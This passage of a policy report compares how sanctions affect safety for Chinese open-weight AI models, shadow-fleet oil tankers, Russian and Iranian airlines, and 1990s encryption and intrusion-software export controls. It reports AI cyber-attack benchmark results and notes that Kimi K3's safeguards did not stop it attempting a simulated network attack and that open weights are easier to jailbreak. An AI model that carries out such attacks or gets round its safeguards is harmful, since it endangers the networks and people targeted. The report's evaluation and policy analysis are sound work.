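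In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so their public versions would block some of this work.

The joint test is also evidence that safety information can cross borders. The White House's September request wouldn't have covered the test, because Kimi K3 isn't an American model.

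### The gap in cyber ability

Also in July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The researchers matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice exercises to expert work, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

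AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The finding applies only to cyber ability, and AISI warned that it might not hold for the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI has less at stake than CAISI in whose models look better, though it relies on American developers for early access to their models.

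In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and its own figures suggest that open models were catching up with part of that jump. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2. Z.ai combined each model's best results over three attempts, which raises the score, but its figure for GLM-5.2 was only three points above CAISI's. On this benchmark, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic had restricted that model as too dangerous for general release. Newer American models in Z.ai's table still scored higher, at above 76.

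Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A ban that keeps a determined attacker away from the best closed models may therefore set them back by only several months' worth of progress, and no one monitors how they use the replacement.

### Safeguards that stay with the weights

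The table shows which safeguards remain when someone runs an open-weight model outside its developer's service.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's host | The user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Yes, unless the host alters the model | Yes, but a user can often undo it |
| Resistance to hijacking learned in training | Yes | Yes, unless the host alters the model | Yes, unless the user alters the model |
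| Filters that check requests and answers | If the developer runs them | If the host adds its own | If the user adds them |
| Monitoring and account closures | If the developer does this | If the host does this | None by an outsider |
| Repair or withdrawal of a faulty model | For all users at once | When the host chooses | When the user chooses |

CAISI's and AISI's reports don't compare the same weights on different hosts. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 only on its own servers and warned that other services might produce different results, especially in tests of safeguards. Capability scores seem similar across setups. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's first report, 24 in its joint report with AISI and 24.4 in Z.ai's own tests. But these scores don't show that safeguards are similar too, because a filter can stop a harmful answer without changing what the model is able to do.

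DeepSeek has come closest to comparing hosts. In its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company tested the model alone and with the "risk control system" that filters conversations on its own service. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, similar to an early version of GPT-4o, and safer with the system on. It also found the unfiltered model much easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek was judging its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of the weights it gives away.

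This makes some restrictions on DeepSeek's app less protective than they look. A user who loses access to the app and switches to a host in Europe keeps personal data out of China but may lose DeepSeek's filters. Whether that user is safer depends on the host's own filters, which regulators that ban an app don't usually check.

### What Chinese developers and institutes have published

Chinese developers publish more about what their models can do than about their safeguards. According to CAISI, Z.ai released no results on safeguards, hijacking or cyber ability for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and admitted in the model card that this ability grew faster than it expected. The card has no results on how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

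Z.ai nevertheless held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part. It contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks. A two-week delay gives defenders time to find and fix some flaws, but it can't limit who uses the model afterwards, and the model card later showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

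Z.ai withheld the weights 19 months after its listing, so the listing hadn't ended its willingness to take such steps.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published more about severe risks. In July 2025 it released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Developers should add safeguards to a model that crosses a yellow line and release it only under controlled conditions, and they should suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red line.

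The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and American models against these lines. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is now out of date because Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a whole network. The framework also doesn't bind Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

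### Zhipu's promises before and after its listing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

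The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List about four weeks before the Paris deadline, saying the company's research helped China's military modernise. Zhipu denies military ties. It missed the deadline and still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

A comparison with other companies weakens the case, based on timing, that the listing made Zhipu abandon its promise. Of the seven Seoul signatories the index covers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Zhipu and the French developer Mistral haven't. Mistral isn't on the Entity List and can sell in both Europe and the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign at Seoul and weren't on the list either, hadn't published frameworks by then. Zhipu also had eight months to publish before it was listed.

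Chinese companies had made a similar set of promises at home in December 2024. The signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, agreed to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment found the wording close to that of the Seoul commitments, with promises to search for severe threats and to be open about what models can and can't do. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so a listing doesn't stop a company from making such promises, though it may affect whether the company keeps them.

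Zhipu's June 2024 paper on GLM-4 reported results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognises unsafe or unethical conduct. Its paper on GLM-4.5 used the same test in August 2025, seven months after the listing. Almost a year later, Zhipu reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. If the listing had made Zhipu stop reporting on safety, it would probably have stopped sooner. SafetyBench is an undemanding test, because a model can pick the right answer about a dangerous act and still help someone carry it out.

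### What the safety indices show

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers using public evidence and company surveys. The table draws on its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) and 2026 index. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Edition | Zhipu / Z.ai (listed) | DeepSeek (not listed) | Alibaba (not listed) |
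|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.62 | 0.37 | Not graded |
| December 2025 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

All three companies score badly, but Zhipu scores highest of the three each time. Between July and December 2025, its score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65. In the next edition, the score of every company in the table fell. When the scores of listed and unlisted companies rise and fall together, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a change in the evidence or in how the panel graded it.

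These scores all date from after the listing, so they can't show whether the listing changed anything. The index's first edition, from December 2024, gave Zhipu a D, the same grade it got a year later. But that edition didn't cover DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the institute has since changed its indicators.

Zhipu's lead may partly reflect its willingness to talk to the Future of Life Institute. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's 2026 survey and whether its leaders signed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had organised. Zhipu answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Its reviewers attributed the Chinese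 companies' grades more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

The grades don't match legal status in the West either. In 2026 xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.33, both below Zhipu and Alibaba. Someone who switches from a restricted Chinese model to a legal Western one may therefore be choosing a developer with a weaker published safety record.

### Why the listing's effect is hard to isolate

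If Zhipu's January 2025 listing had no effect, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba were otherwise alike, Zhipu's safety record would still have a one-in-three chance of declining the most afterward. To reduce that chance to 5%, a threshold researchers often use, a study would need to compare Zhipu with 19 unlisted companies. China doesn't have that many developers at the same level, and hardly any have safety documents from both before and after the listing.

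The companies also differ in other ways. Zhipu floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which brought new disclosure rules and investors. It signed at Seoul when DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't, so it may have cared more about its reputation abroad from the start. DeepSeek was also a poor comparison from 2025 onwards, because a US committee had approved adding it to the list. If DeepSeek expected to be added, it may have changed its behaviour too.

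Zhipu's case also provides little evidence about what happens when a developer loses a market, because the listing, unlike the ban in the earlier worked example, didn't take away its customers. CAISI reports that Zhipu's revenue reached $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. A listing could still harm safety work by making chips scarce, so that testing competes with training for computing power, or by making American researchers reluctant to work with the company. Zhipu hasn't published how much computing power or staff time it devotes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

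## What sanctions did to safety in oil shipping and aviation

Zhipu has been on the Entity List for less than two years and has published little about safety. The record is much longer for oil tankers and airliners, which their industries have registered, inspected and investigated for decades. Sanctions have cut many Russian and Iranian operators in both industries off from Western insurers, manufacturers and repair shops. Some of these measures are export controls, but people in both industries usually call them sanctions.

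### Who keeps a tanker safe

Every merchant ship must register with a country and fly its flag. Under Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, that country (the flag state) must exercise effective control over the ship, which includes inspecting it and investigating its accidents. "Open registries" accept foreign-owned ships, and some compete for business with low fees and light rules. An owner who dislikes one country's demands can therefore re-register the ship in another, which takes only paperwork.

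Insurers provide another check. An international treaty requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to be insured against spills. Twelve mutual insurers, mostly European, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and they can inspect a ship or refuse to insure it.

Inspectors in the ports a ship visits also check it, whatever its flag. A tanker normally has all three checks, and sanctions weakened each of them.

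### From open registries to false flags to the Russian flag

The United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil in 2018. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from insuring or shipping Russian crude sold above a price cap, initially $60 a barrel. To get around these rules, traders needed tankers that could operate without Western services. The result was the "shadow fleet", mostly old tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance.

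FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates the shadow fleet at about 1,000 tankers, or 15–20% of the world total. Any such estimate depends on which ships the analyst counts as shadow tankers. Figures for the oil they carry are firmer. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reported that sanctioned shadow tankers moved 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026.

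The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group that favours tougher enforcement, traced the ships' changes of flag in *Russian flag refuge* (2026). The ships first relied on open registries. When Western governments pressured those registries, many ships began to fly false flags, claiming registrations they didn't have. European navies and coastguards then started to detain them, and many moved to the Russian flag. Of the vessels that joined Russia's registry after January 2025, 56% had flown at least one false flag since coming under sanctions.

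| Flag | Recent change | Who answers for the ship's safety | Can a foreign warship board it on the high seas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry | Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel; Panama has cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025 | The country that runs the registry | Usually only with that country's consent |
| False flag | Down from 101 shadow vessels in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026 | Nobody | Yes, to check its nationality |
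| Russian flag | Registry up from 280 vessels in January 2025 to 382 in June 2026 | Russia | Usually only with Russia's consent |

The move to the Russian flag then sped up. After the British navy seized a tanker in the English Channel in mid-June, another 86 ships linked to the shadow fleet joined the Russian registry between July and early October 2026, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). No falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in the two months to early September, according to the maritime data company Windward, cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026).

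False flags remain common elsewhere. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 falsely flagged ships by November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). That total includes ships with no link to Russian oil, so it doesn't contradict CREA's figures.

This is better evidence of displacement than anything available for AI users, because analysts can follow each hull by its permanent identification number. It also shows a few penalties changing the behaviour of many owners. Windward counted at least 23 detentions of falsely flagged vessels between December 2024 and September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Flagged Fleet Expands Amid Sanctions* (2026). That is about 2% of a fleet of 1,000, yet the number of false flags more than halved. Drezner's theory of threats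 would predict a similar effect.

But re-registering ships in Russia did not necessarily improve their condition. Authorities detained ships for having no valid flag, and owners could fix that with a Russian registration without making repairs. Registration does make Russia legally responsible for a ship, but Russia may not act on that responsibility. In March 2026, the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas aboard, then drifted for more than a month. CREA reports that Russia mounted no salvage operation and left the problem to Libya, Malta and Italy.

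### The Caroline Bezengi

The worst recent accident in the shadow fleet began on 8 June 2026, when an explosion flooded the engine room of the Caroline Bezengi off Yemen. The tanker, built in 2001, was carrying roughly 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India. Its crew left three days later, and on 30 June the ship ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). Security sources suspected a limpet mine, but no government has confirmed the cause.

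Oman put the oil slick at about 390 square kilometres on 10 August (AlaaElDin, Saul and Abnett, *Oman Says Spill From Grounded Shadow Oil Tanker Covers 400 Square Kilometers*, 2026). Two days later, an oil-spill specialist who had studied satellite images put it at more than 2,000 square kilometres (MarineLink, *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline*, 2026). A major salvage effort began only in mid-August (Schuler, *Major Salvage Effort Begins for Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker Off Oman*, 2026). Satellite images show that the ship was still leaking on 11 September (The Maritime Executive, *Monsoon Weather Abates, but the Caroline Bezengi is Still Leaking Crude*, 2026).

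Nobody who would normally pay for the clean-up did so. The registered owner had dissolved, and the ship had no recognised Western insurer. Oman was covering most of the cost in August, according to *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026). Estimates of the total run from $200 million to $500 million.

Sanctions don't explain all of this. A mine could disable a new tanker as easily as an old one, and monsoon weather kept salvors away for part of the summer. The international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills refused to pay because it was treating the explosion as an act of war, an exclusion that also applies to well-insured ships. Sanctions probably did the most harm during the 22 days the tanker was adrift. A solvent owner with a reputable insurer would have had strong reasons to send a tug before the ship reached the rocks. According to MarineLink, insurers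 and analysts also thought the rules on sanctions and war were slowing the response.

### New risk or old ships

Owners usually scrap tankers at 20 to 25 years old, so many ships in the shadow fleet were already near the end of their working lives when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A tanker built in 2001, for example, was 21 years old. Sanctions created buyers who would pay to keep these ships at sea. The added risk comes from the extra years of service, the loss of demanding insurers, and crews who turn off or falsify the signals that show other ships where they are.

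The Ceres I shows how hard it is to separate these causes. This supertanker, also built in 2001, had carried Iranian crude and changed its flag from Libya's to Panama's and then São Tomé and Príncipe's between 2019 and 2021, according to Lloyd's List. In July 2024 it collided with the Hafnia Nile, a tanker built in 2017, off Singapore and Malaysia. It allegedly left the scene, and Malaysian authorities intercepted it two days later (S&P Global, 2024).

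Singapore charged two people from the newer ship, the Hafnia Nile, over its collision with the sanctioned shadow-fleet tanker Ceres I. Prosecutors allege that the Hafnia Nile's watch officer failed to keep a proper lookout (Infomarine, *Hafnia Nile crew charged over collision with sanctioned tanker Ceres I*). The collision killed one person aboard the Ceres I. The old tanker's position signals were irregular at the time, which may have made it harder to avoid, but its age and condition don't seem to have caused the crash. It was later released and apparently still trades, with its flag listed as unknown (The Maritime Executive, *Singapore Charges Two from Hafnia Nile with Causing Fatal Tanker Collision*).

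To measure how much risk sanctions added, researchers would have to compare accidents per year at sea for tankers of the same age inside and outside the sanctioned trade. A list of shadow-fleet accidents isn't enough, because old tankers in lawful trade have accidents too.

### What port inspection can still reach

Port state control is a country's power to inspect foreign ships in its ports. Officers check a ship's certificates, equipment and crew, and can hold it until the owner fixes serious faults. They apply international safety treaties even to ships whose flag state never joined them, so an owner can't escape the rules by changing flag.

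Members of the Paris Memorandum, which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, and the Tokyo Memorandum, which covers the Asia-Pacific, share inspection results in regional databases and inspect the ships with the worst records first. A ship that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the Paris region. An owner who neglects safety therefore risks losing a whole market but can regain access by repairing the ship, which is the kind of condition the earlier worked example called for.

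The inspection system depends on ships coming into port. A tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India or China can pass through the Danish straits and the English Channel without calling anywhere in Western Europe, and the law of the sea limits what coastal states may do to passing ships. India and China belong to inspection agreements of their own, but their officials have less interest in stopping cheap oil. Sanctions also damaged information sharing, because the Paris Memorandum suspended Russia's maritime authority in 2022.

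Warships may board a vessel if they reasonably suspect that it is stateless. An EU naval force used this power on 1 December 2026 to board the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, and confirmed that it was stateless. But checking a ship's papers is a poor substitute for inspecting its hull and engines, and warships largely lose this power to board when the ship takes the Russian flag.

### What Russian airlines lost

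An airliner depends on its manufacturer for as long as it flies. It needs certified parts, engine overhauls in specialised workshops, current manuals and regular navigation data updates. Regulators publish orders to fix dangerous defects, but the detailed repair instructions often come from the manufacturer. In early 2022 the EU and the United States banned the sale of aircraft parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines. Since then the airlines have bought parts through other countries, taken them from parked aircraft or used Russian substitutes.

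In June 2026 the newspaper *Kommersant* found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines weren't flying, according to HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). Among the airlines outside the state-controlled Aeroflot group, the share was nearly 30%. S7, the biggest private airline, had parked about 32% of its fleet, mainly because of engine problems in its Airbus jets, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). Engine defects have also grounded newer Airbus jets in other countries, so sanctions may better explain why S7 can't get its engines repaired than why they need repair.

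Parked aircraft are a sign of economic damage, but they are also mildly reassuring about safety, because an airline that grounds a faulty jet is still following its own rules.

### Malfunctions up, accidents down

The Russian safety figures for 2025 point in opposite directions.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment malfunctions at Russian airlines that led to a cancellation or emergency landing, January to late November | Just over 200 | More than 800 | Comes from a monitoring channel and isn't adjusted for the number of flights |
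| Accidents in Russia and other states in a regional aviation agreement | 46 | 31 | Covers all kinds of civil flying, not only airlines |
| Fatal accidents in the same states | 19 | 14 | As above |
| Deaths in the same states | 65 | 77 | One crash caused 48 of the deaths in 2025 |
| Accidents per million flights worldwide | 1.42 | 1.32 | Not a figure for Russia |

*Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports a fourfold rise in malfunctions, which Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, calculated from a channel called Aviaincident. The rise came in a single year, although sanctions had been in force since 2022. Parts shortages may have worsened gradually and then sharply, or the channel may have found more cases. It is hard to tell which without knowing how the channel collects reports.

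The Interstate Aviation Committee's *IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2025* gives the regional accident figures. The Moscow-based committee investigates accidents for Russia and several other former Soviet states. Russia had 27 of the 31 accidents and 73 of the deaths, according to TASS. In the past ten years, only 2019 had fewer accidents in Russian commercial aviation, according to the committee's *The IAC Chairman took part in the meeting of the Public Council*. The committee has reason to avoid offending Russian airlines, but fatal crashes are difficult to hide, and it also used its report to criticise aviation authorities for failing to carry out its recommendations.

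Both sets of figures could be right. Airliners have backup systems, and crews train for failures, so most malfunctions end in a delay or a safe landing. More malfunctions should still raise the risk of an accident, but accidents are so rare that the change could take years to show.

Suppose a country's airlines make a million flights a year at the 2025 world average of 1.32 accidents per million, as reported by the airline association IATA (2026). If accidents happen independently, the country has about a 15% chance of three or more accidents in a year through bad luck alone. If the true rate doubles to 2.64, it still has about a 26% chance of one accident or none. A single year's accident count therefore can't prove or rule out a large rise in risk.

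The deadliest Russian plane crash of 2025 also doesn't clearly show whether sanctions made flying less safe. In July, an Antonov An-24 crashed in the Far East, killing all 48 people aboard. Investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause, and the aircraft was a Soviet design, so it didn't depend on Boeing or Airbus for parts. It was built in 1976 and, like the tankers, was old long before the sanctions, though they may have helped keep it in service by making replacements scarce.

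Figures for 2026 will be even harder to interpret because of the war. Flight cancellations doubled in the first nine months as drone alerts disrupted airports (The Moscow Times, *Flight Cancellations Double in Russia in First 9 Months of 2026*, 2026), and passenger traffic fell 7% over the summer (The Moscow Times, *Russian Summer Air Travel Fell Amid Surge in Daily Drone Attacks*, 2026). Cancellations are now a poor measure of maintenance problems, and fewer flights would mean fewer accidents even if each flight were just as risky as before.

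### Iran's longer experience

Iranian airlines have had trouble buying American aircraft and parts since 1979. US rules also restricted the sale of Airbus jets because they contain many American components. Some airlines kept old Boeings flying, and others bought or leased Soviet designs. In July 2009 a Caspian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 crashed after an engine broke apart, killing all 168 people aboard. In January 2011 an Iran Air Boeing 727 from the 1970s crashed in bad weather, killing 77 people. Investigators blamed icing and the crew's handling of the engines.

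The Tupolev is the better example of displacement, because the airline was flying it in place of Western aircraft that it couldn't easily buy. But Iran also has mountains, difficult winters and its own problems with airline oversight. Its accident record fits the view that sanctions made flying more dangerous, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Exemptions for aviation safety

US sanctions on Iran contain a safety exemption. The Treasury may license exports of goods, services and technology that protect civil aviation or keep American-made passenger aircraft safe. It decides case by case, so a supplier must apply and wait. The supplier must also find a bank willing to handle the payment, and a small sale may not be worth the trouble.

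Companies have used such licences, but the clearest example came under a separate, more generous licensing policy for aircraft safety, which the United States adopted after Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in 2013. Boeing reported selling Iran Air about $120,000 worth of manuals, drawings, charts and data in 2014. Up-to-date manuals help mechanics avoid mistakes, but that sum wouldn't pay for a single engine overhaul. The 2015 nuclear deal did more, because it allowed Iran Air to buy new aircraft. The airline had received 11 from Airbus and ATR when the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and five more arrived that August, just before sanctions returned. The standing exemption survived the withdrawal, but there is no good public record of how many applications the Treasury has granted or refused, and nobody can count the crashes that licensed parts prevented.

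The EU's exemption for Russia is much narrower. Its 2022 ban covered technical assistance as well as parts, so a European engineer who explained a component at an international meeting with Russians present might have broken the law. In July 2022 the EU allowed exchanges of information needed to set technical standards at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The exemption protects the rules that all airlines share, but doesn't let anyone sell Russia parts or repair Russian aircraft.

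ICAO has continued to set standards with Russia as a member, which is consistent with the exemption working. This is weak evidence, because the work might have continued without the exemption, with European engineers saying less. No public record shows how often anyone relied on the exemption.

ICAO's rules entitle the countries that designed, built and registered an aircraft to send representatives to an accident investigation abroad, and this right doesn't depend on a sanctions official granting a licence. The Interstate Aviation Committee took part in 18 investigations this way in 2025, though its announcement doesn't name the countries, so it doesn't prove that Russian and Western investigators worked together. Anyone drafting a safety exemption for AI would have to choose between a standing right like this one and case-by-case permission.

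### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When a navy detains a tanker, the fleet has one ship fewer, but a government that seizes a server running DeepSeek's weights leaves every other copy untouched, and a new copy costs almost nothing.

Oil also has to come ashore somewhere, which gives inspectors in the buyer's country a chance to board the ship, but someone who runs open weights on a private computer never has to bring them to an inspector. Hosts and app stores are the closest equivalent to ports. Inspectors could require a host to show which filters it uses, wherever the model's developer is based, but this would cover only the people who use that host.

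Model weights also don't wear out. A Russian airline without spare parts must eventually ground its aircraft, while a downloaded model will work as well in ten years as it does today. Its safeguards may become less effective, though, as people find new jailbreaks. A user cut off from the developer may miss a corrected version, much as an airline might miss a repair instruction, and has no reason to stop using the flawed one because it still works.

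Unlike aircraft, hosted models need their supplier every time someone uses them. Russian airlines kept most of their Western jets flying for more than four years after the manufacturers left, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the US order in June 2026. Such a fast cutoff leaves no period of slow decline in which a regulator could notice safety getting worse.

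## What export controls did to encryption and security research

AI models are software and cost almost nothing to copy, so earlier export controls on software are a closer precedent than controls on oil or aircraft. In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to control hacking tools, and in 2019 the US government restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. All three controls had a security purpose, but they also hindered people trying to keep computers secure.

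### A weaker version for foreigners

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys make it harder to break. In the 1990s, US rules capped the keys for RSA, a common encryption method, at 512 bits in web-security software for export, according to DigiCert's *FREAK*. Americans could use longer keys. Officials expected that only the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, could break the export version, according to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015). In theory, the agency could then read the messages of foreign spies and criminals while ordinary thieves could not.

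The two versions had to work together, so an American shop that wanted foreign customers needed a server that accepted both weak and strong keys. The government later relaxed the limit, and by 2000 browsers could use stronger encryption, but many servers kept accepting weak keys so that older browsers could still connect. In 2005 the developers of Apache, a popular web-server program, added a 512-bit setting for export-grade connections.

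In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit servers' continued support for weak export-grade encryption, which had seemed harmless because modern browsers never asked for it. When a browser connects to a site, it lists the encryption methods it accepts and the server picks one. An attacker who could intercept the connection could trick both sides into using the weak method, and then break it. The first attack, FREAK, relied on browser bugs. The second, Logjam, relied on a flaw in the protocol's design, so even a browser without bugs was at risk.

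Researchers scanned the internet in March 2015 to count the exposed sites. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), and the Logjam figures come from Adrian and colleagues.

| Secure web servers | Exposed to FREAK | Exposed to Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Those with a certificate that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |

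A week after the FREAK announcement, the list of popular sites that still accepted export-grade keys included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal government's jobs service and the University of Michigan, whose researchers compiled the list. A rule meant to keep foreigners' encryption weak had left American institutions exposed 15 years after browsers moved to stronger keys.

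These figures are counts of exposed sites, not attacks. A visitor was in danger only if the browser was also vulnerable and an attacker could intercept its connection to the site. But by then the attack no longer required an intelligence agency's resources, because breaking a server's export-grade key cost about $100, according to Threatpost (2016).

Repairs came quickly after the researchers reported the flaws. They warned the main browser makers about Logjam before publishing, and several began to refuse short keys. By the last count that Durumeric and colleagues posted, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable to FREAK had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%. Among popular domains, the vulnerable share had fallen only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

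Siegmann and Anderljung's formula for the Brussels effect includes the developer's cost of maintaining a second version. With encryption, users bore much of the burden of having two versions, and continued to bear it long after the law stopped requiring them.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among countries (41 in 2013) to coordinate their export controls. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and technology, then write the controls into their own laws. During the Arab Spring of 2011, evidence emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In response, Britain and France got "intrusion software" added to the list in 2013, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

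The agreement defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences, and then either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. It controlled the technology needed to develop such software and the products that create, deliver or operate it, such as the packages companies sell to police forces, but not the software itself.

Security researchers worried most about the control on technology. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. To convince the manufacturer, the researcher may have to send code that demonstrates the flaw, and that code could also help someone develop intrusion software. Export rules exempt published information, but a responsible researcher keeps a flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. The rules therefore made it legally safer to publish the flaw at once, which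 would also reveal it to criminals.

The US draft rule of May 2015 confirmed some of these fears. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring a licence to export controlled items to any country except Canada. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally refuse licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office.

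The bureau wasn't trying to stop security research. It expected to issue broad licences, promised favourable treatment for many exports to close allies and asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate work. But even generous licensing takes time, and Microsoft objected that people responding to a newly found flaw would need a licence before they could exchange the information required to fix it. Privacy International had campaigned against spyware exports, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) also called the draft's protections for research too weak.

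The bureau tried to reassure critics by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions, but this led to more complaints, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. It withdrew the draft after the comment period ended in July 2015. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek the control's removal from the international list. American negotiators failed to persuade the other members that December but partly succeeded a year later.

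### What the 2017 text changed

The December 2017 text exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and defines both as processes for sharing information. It also narrows the control on software to products designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempts updates that a system's owner has authorised.

The exemptions cover technology but not software, so a legitimate security tool could still need a licence if it fell within the definition. National authorities also kept the right to check compliance. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, warned in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that each country could also add its own rules.

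Getting the exemptions took four years. The US government negotiated them with help from Moussouris and another technical expert, after pressure from security companies, researchers and members of Congress. Meanwhile, the control did not apply in the US because the draft had been withdrawn, but Moussouris wrote that every other member had already adopted it.

It is hard to tell how much harm the control did in those countries. Moussouris argued that it could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a computer worm that spread worldwide in May 2017, by days or weeks. She gave no example of a delay, even though most members already had the control by then.

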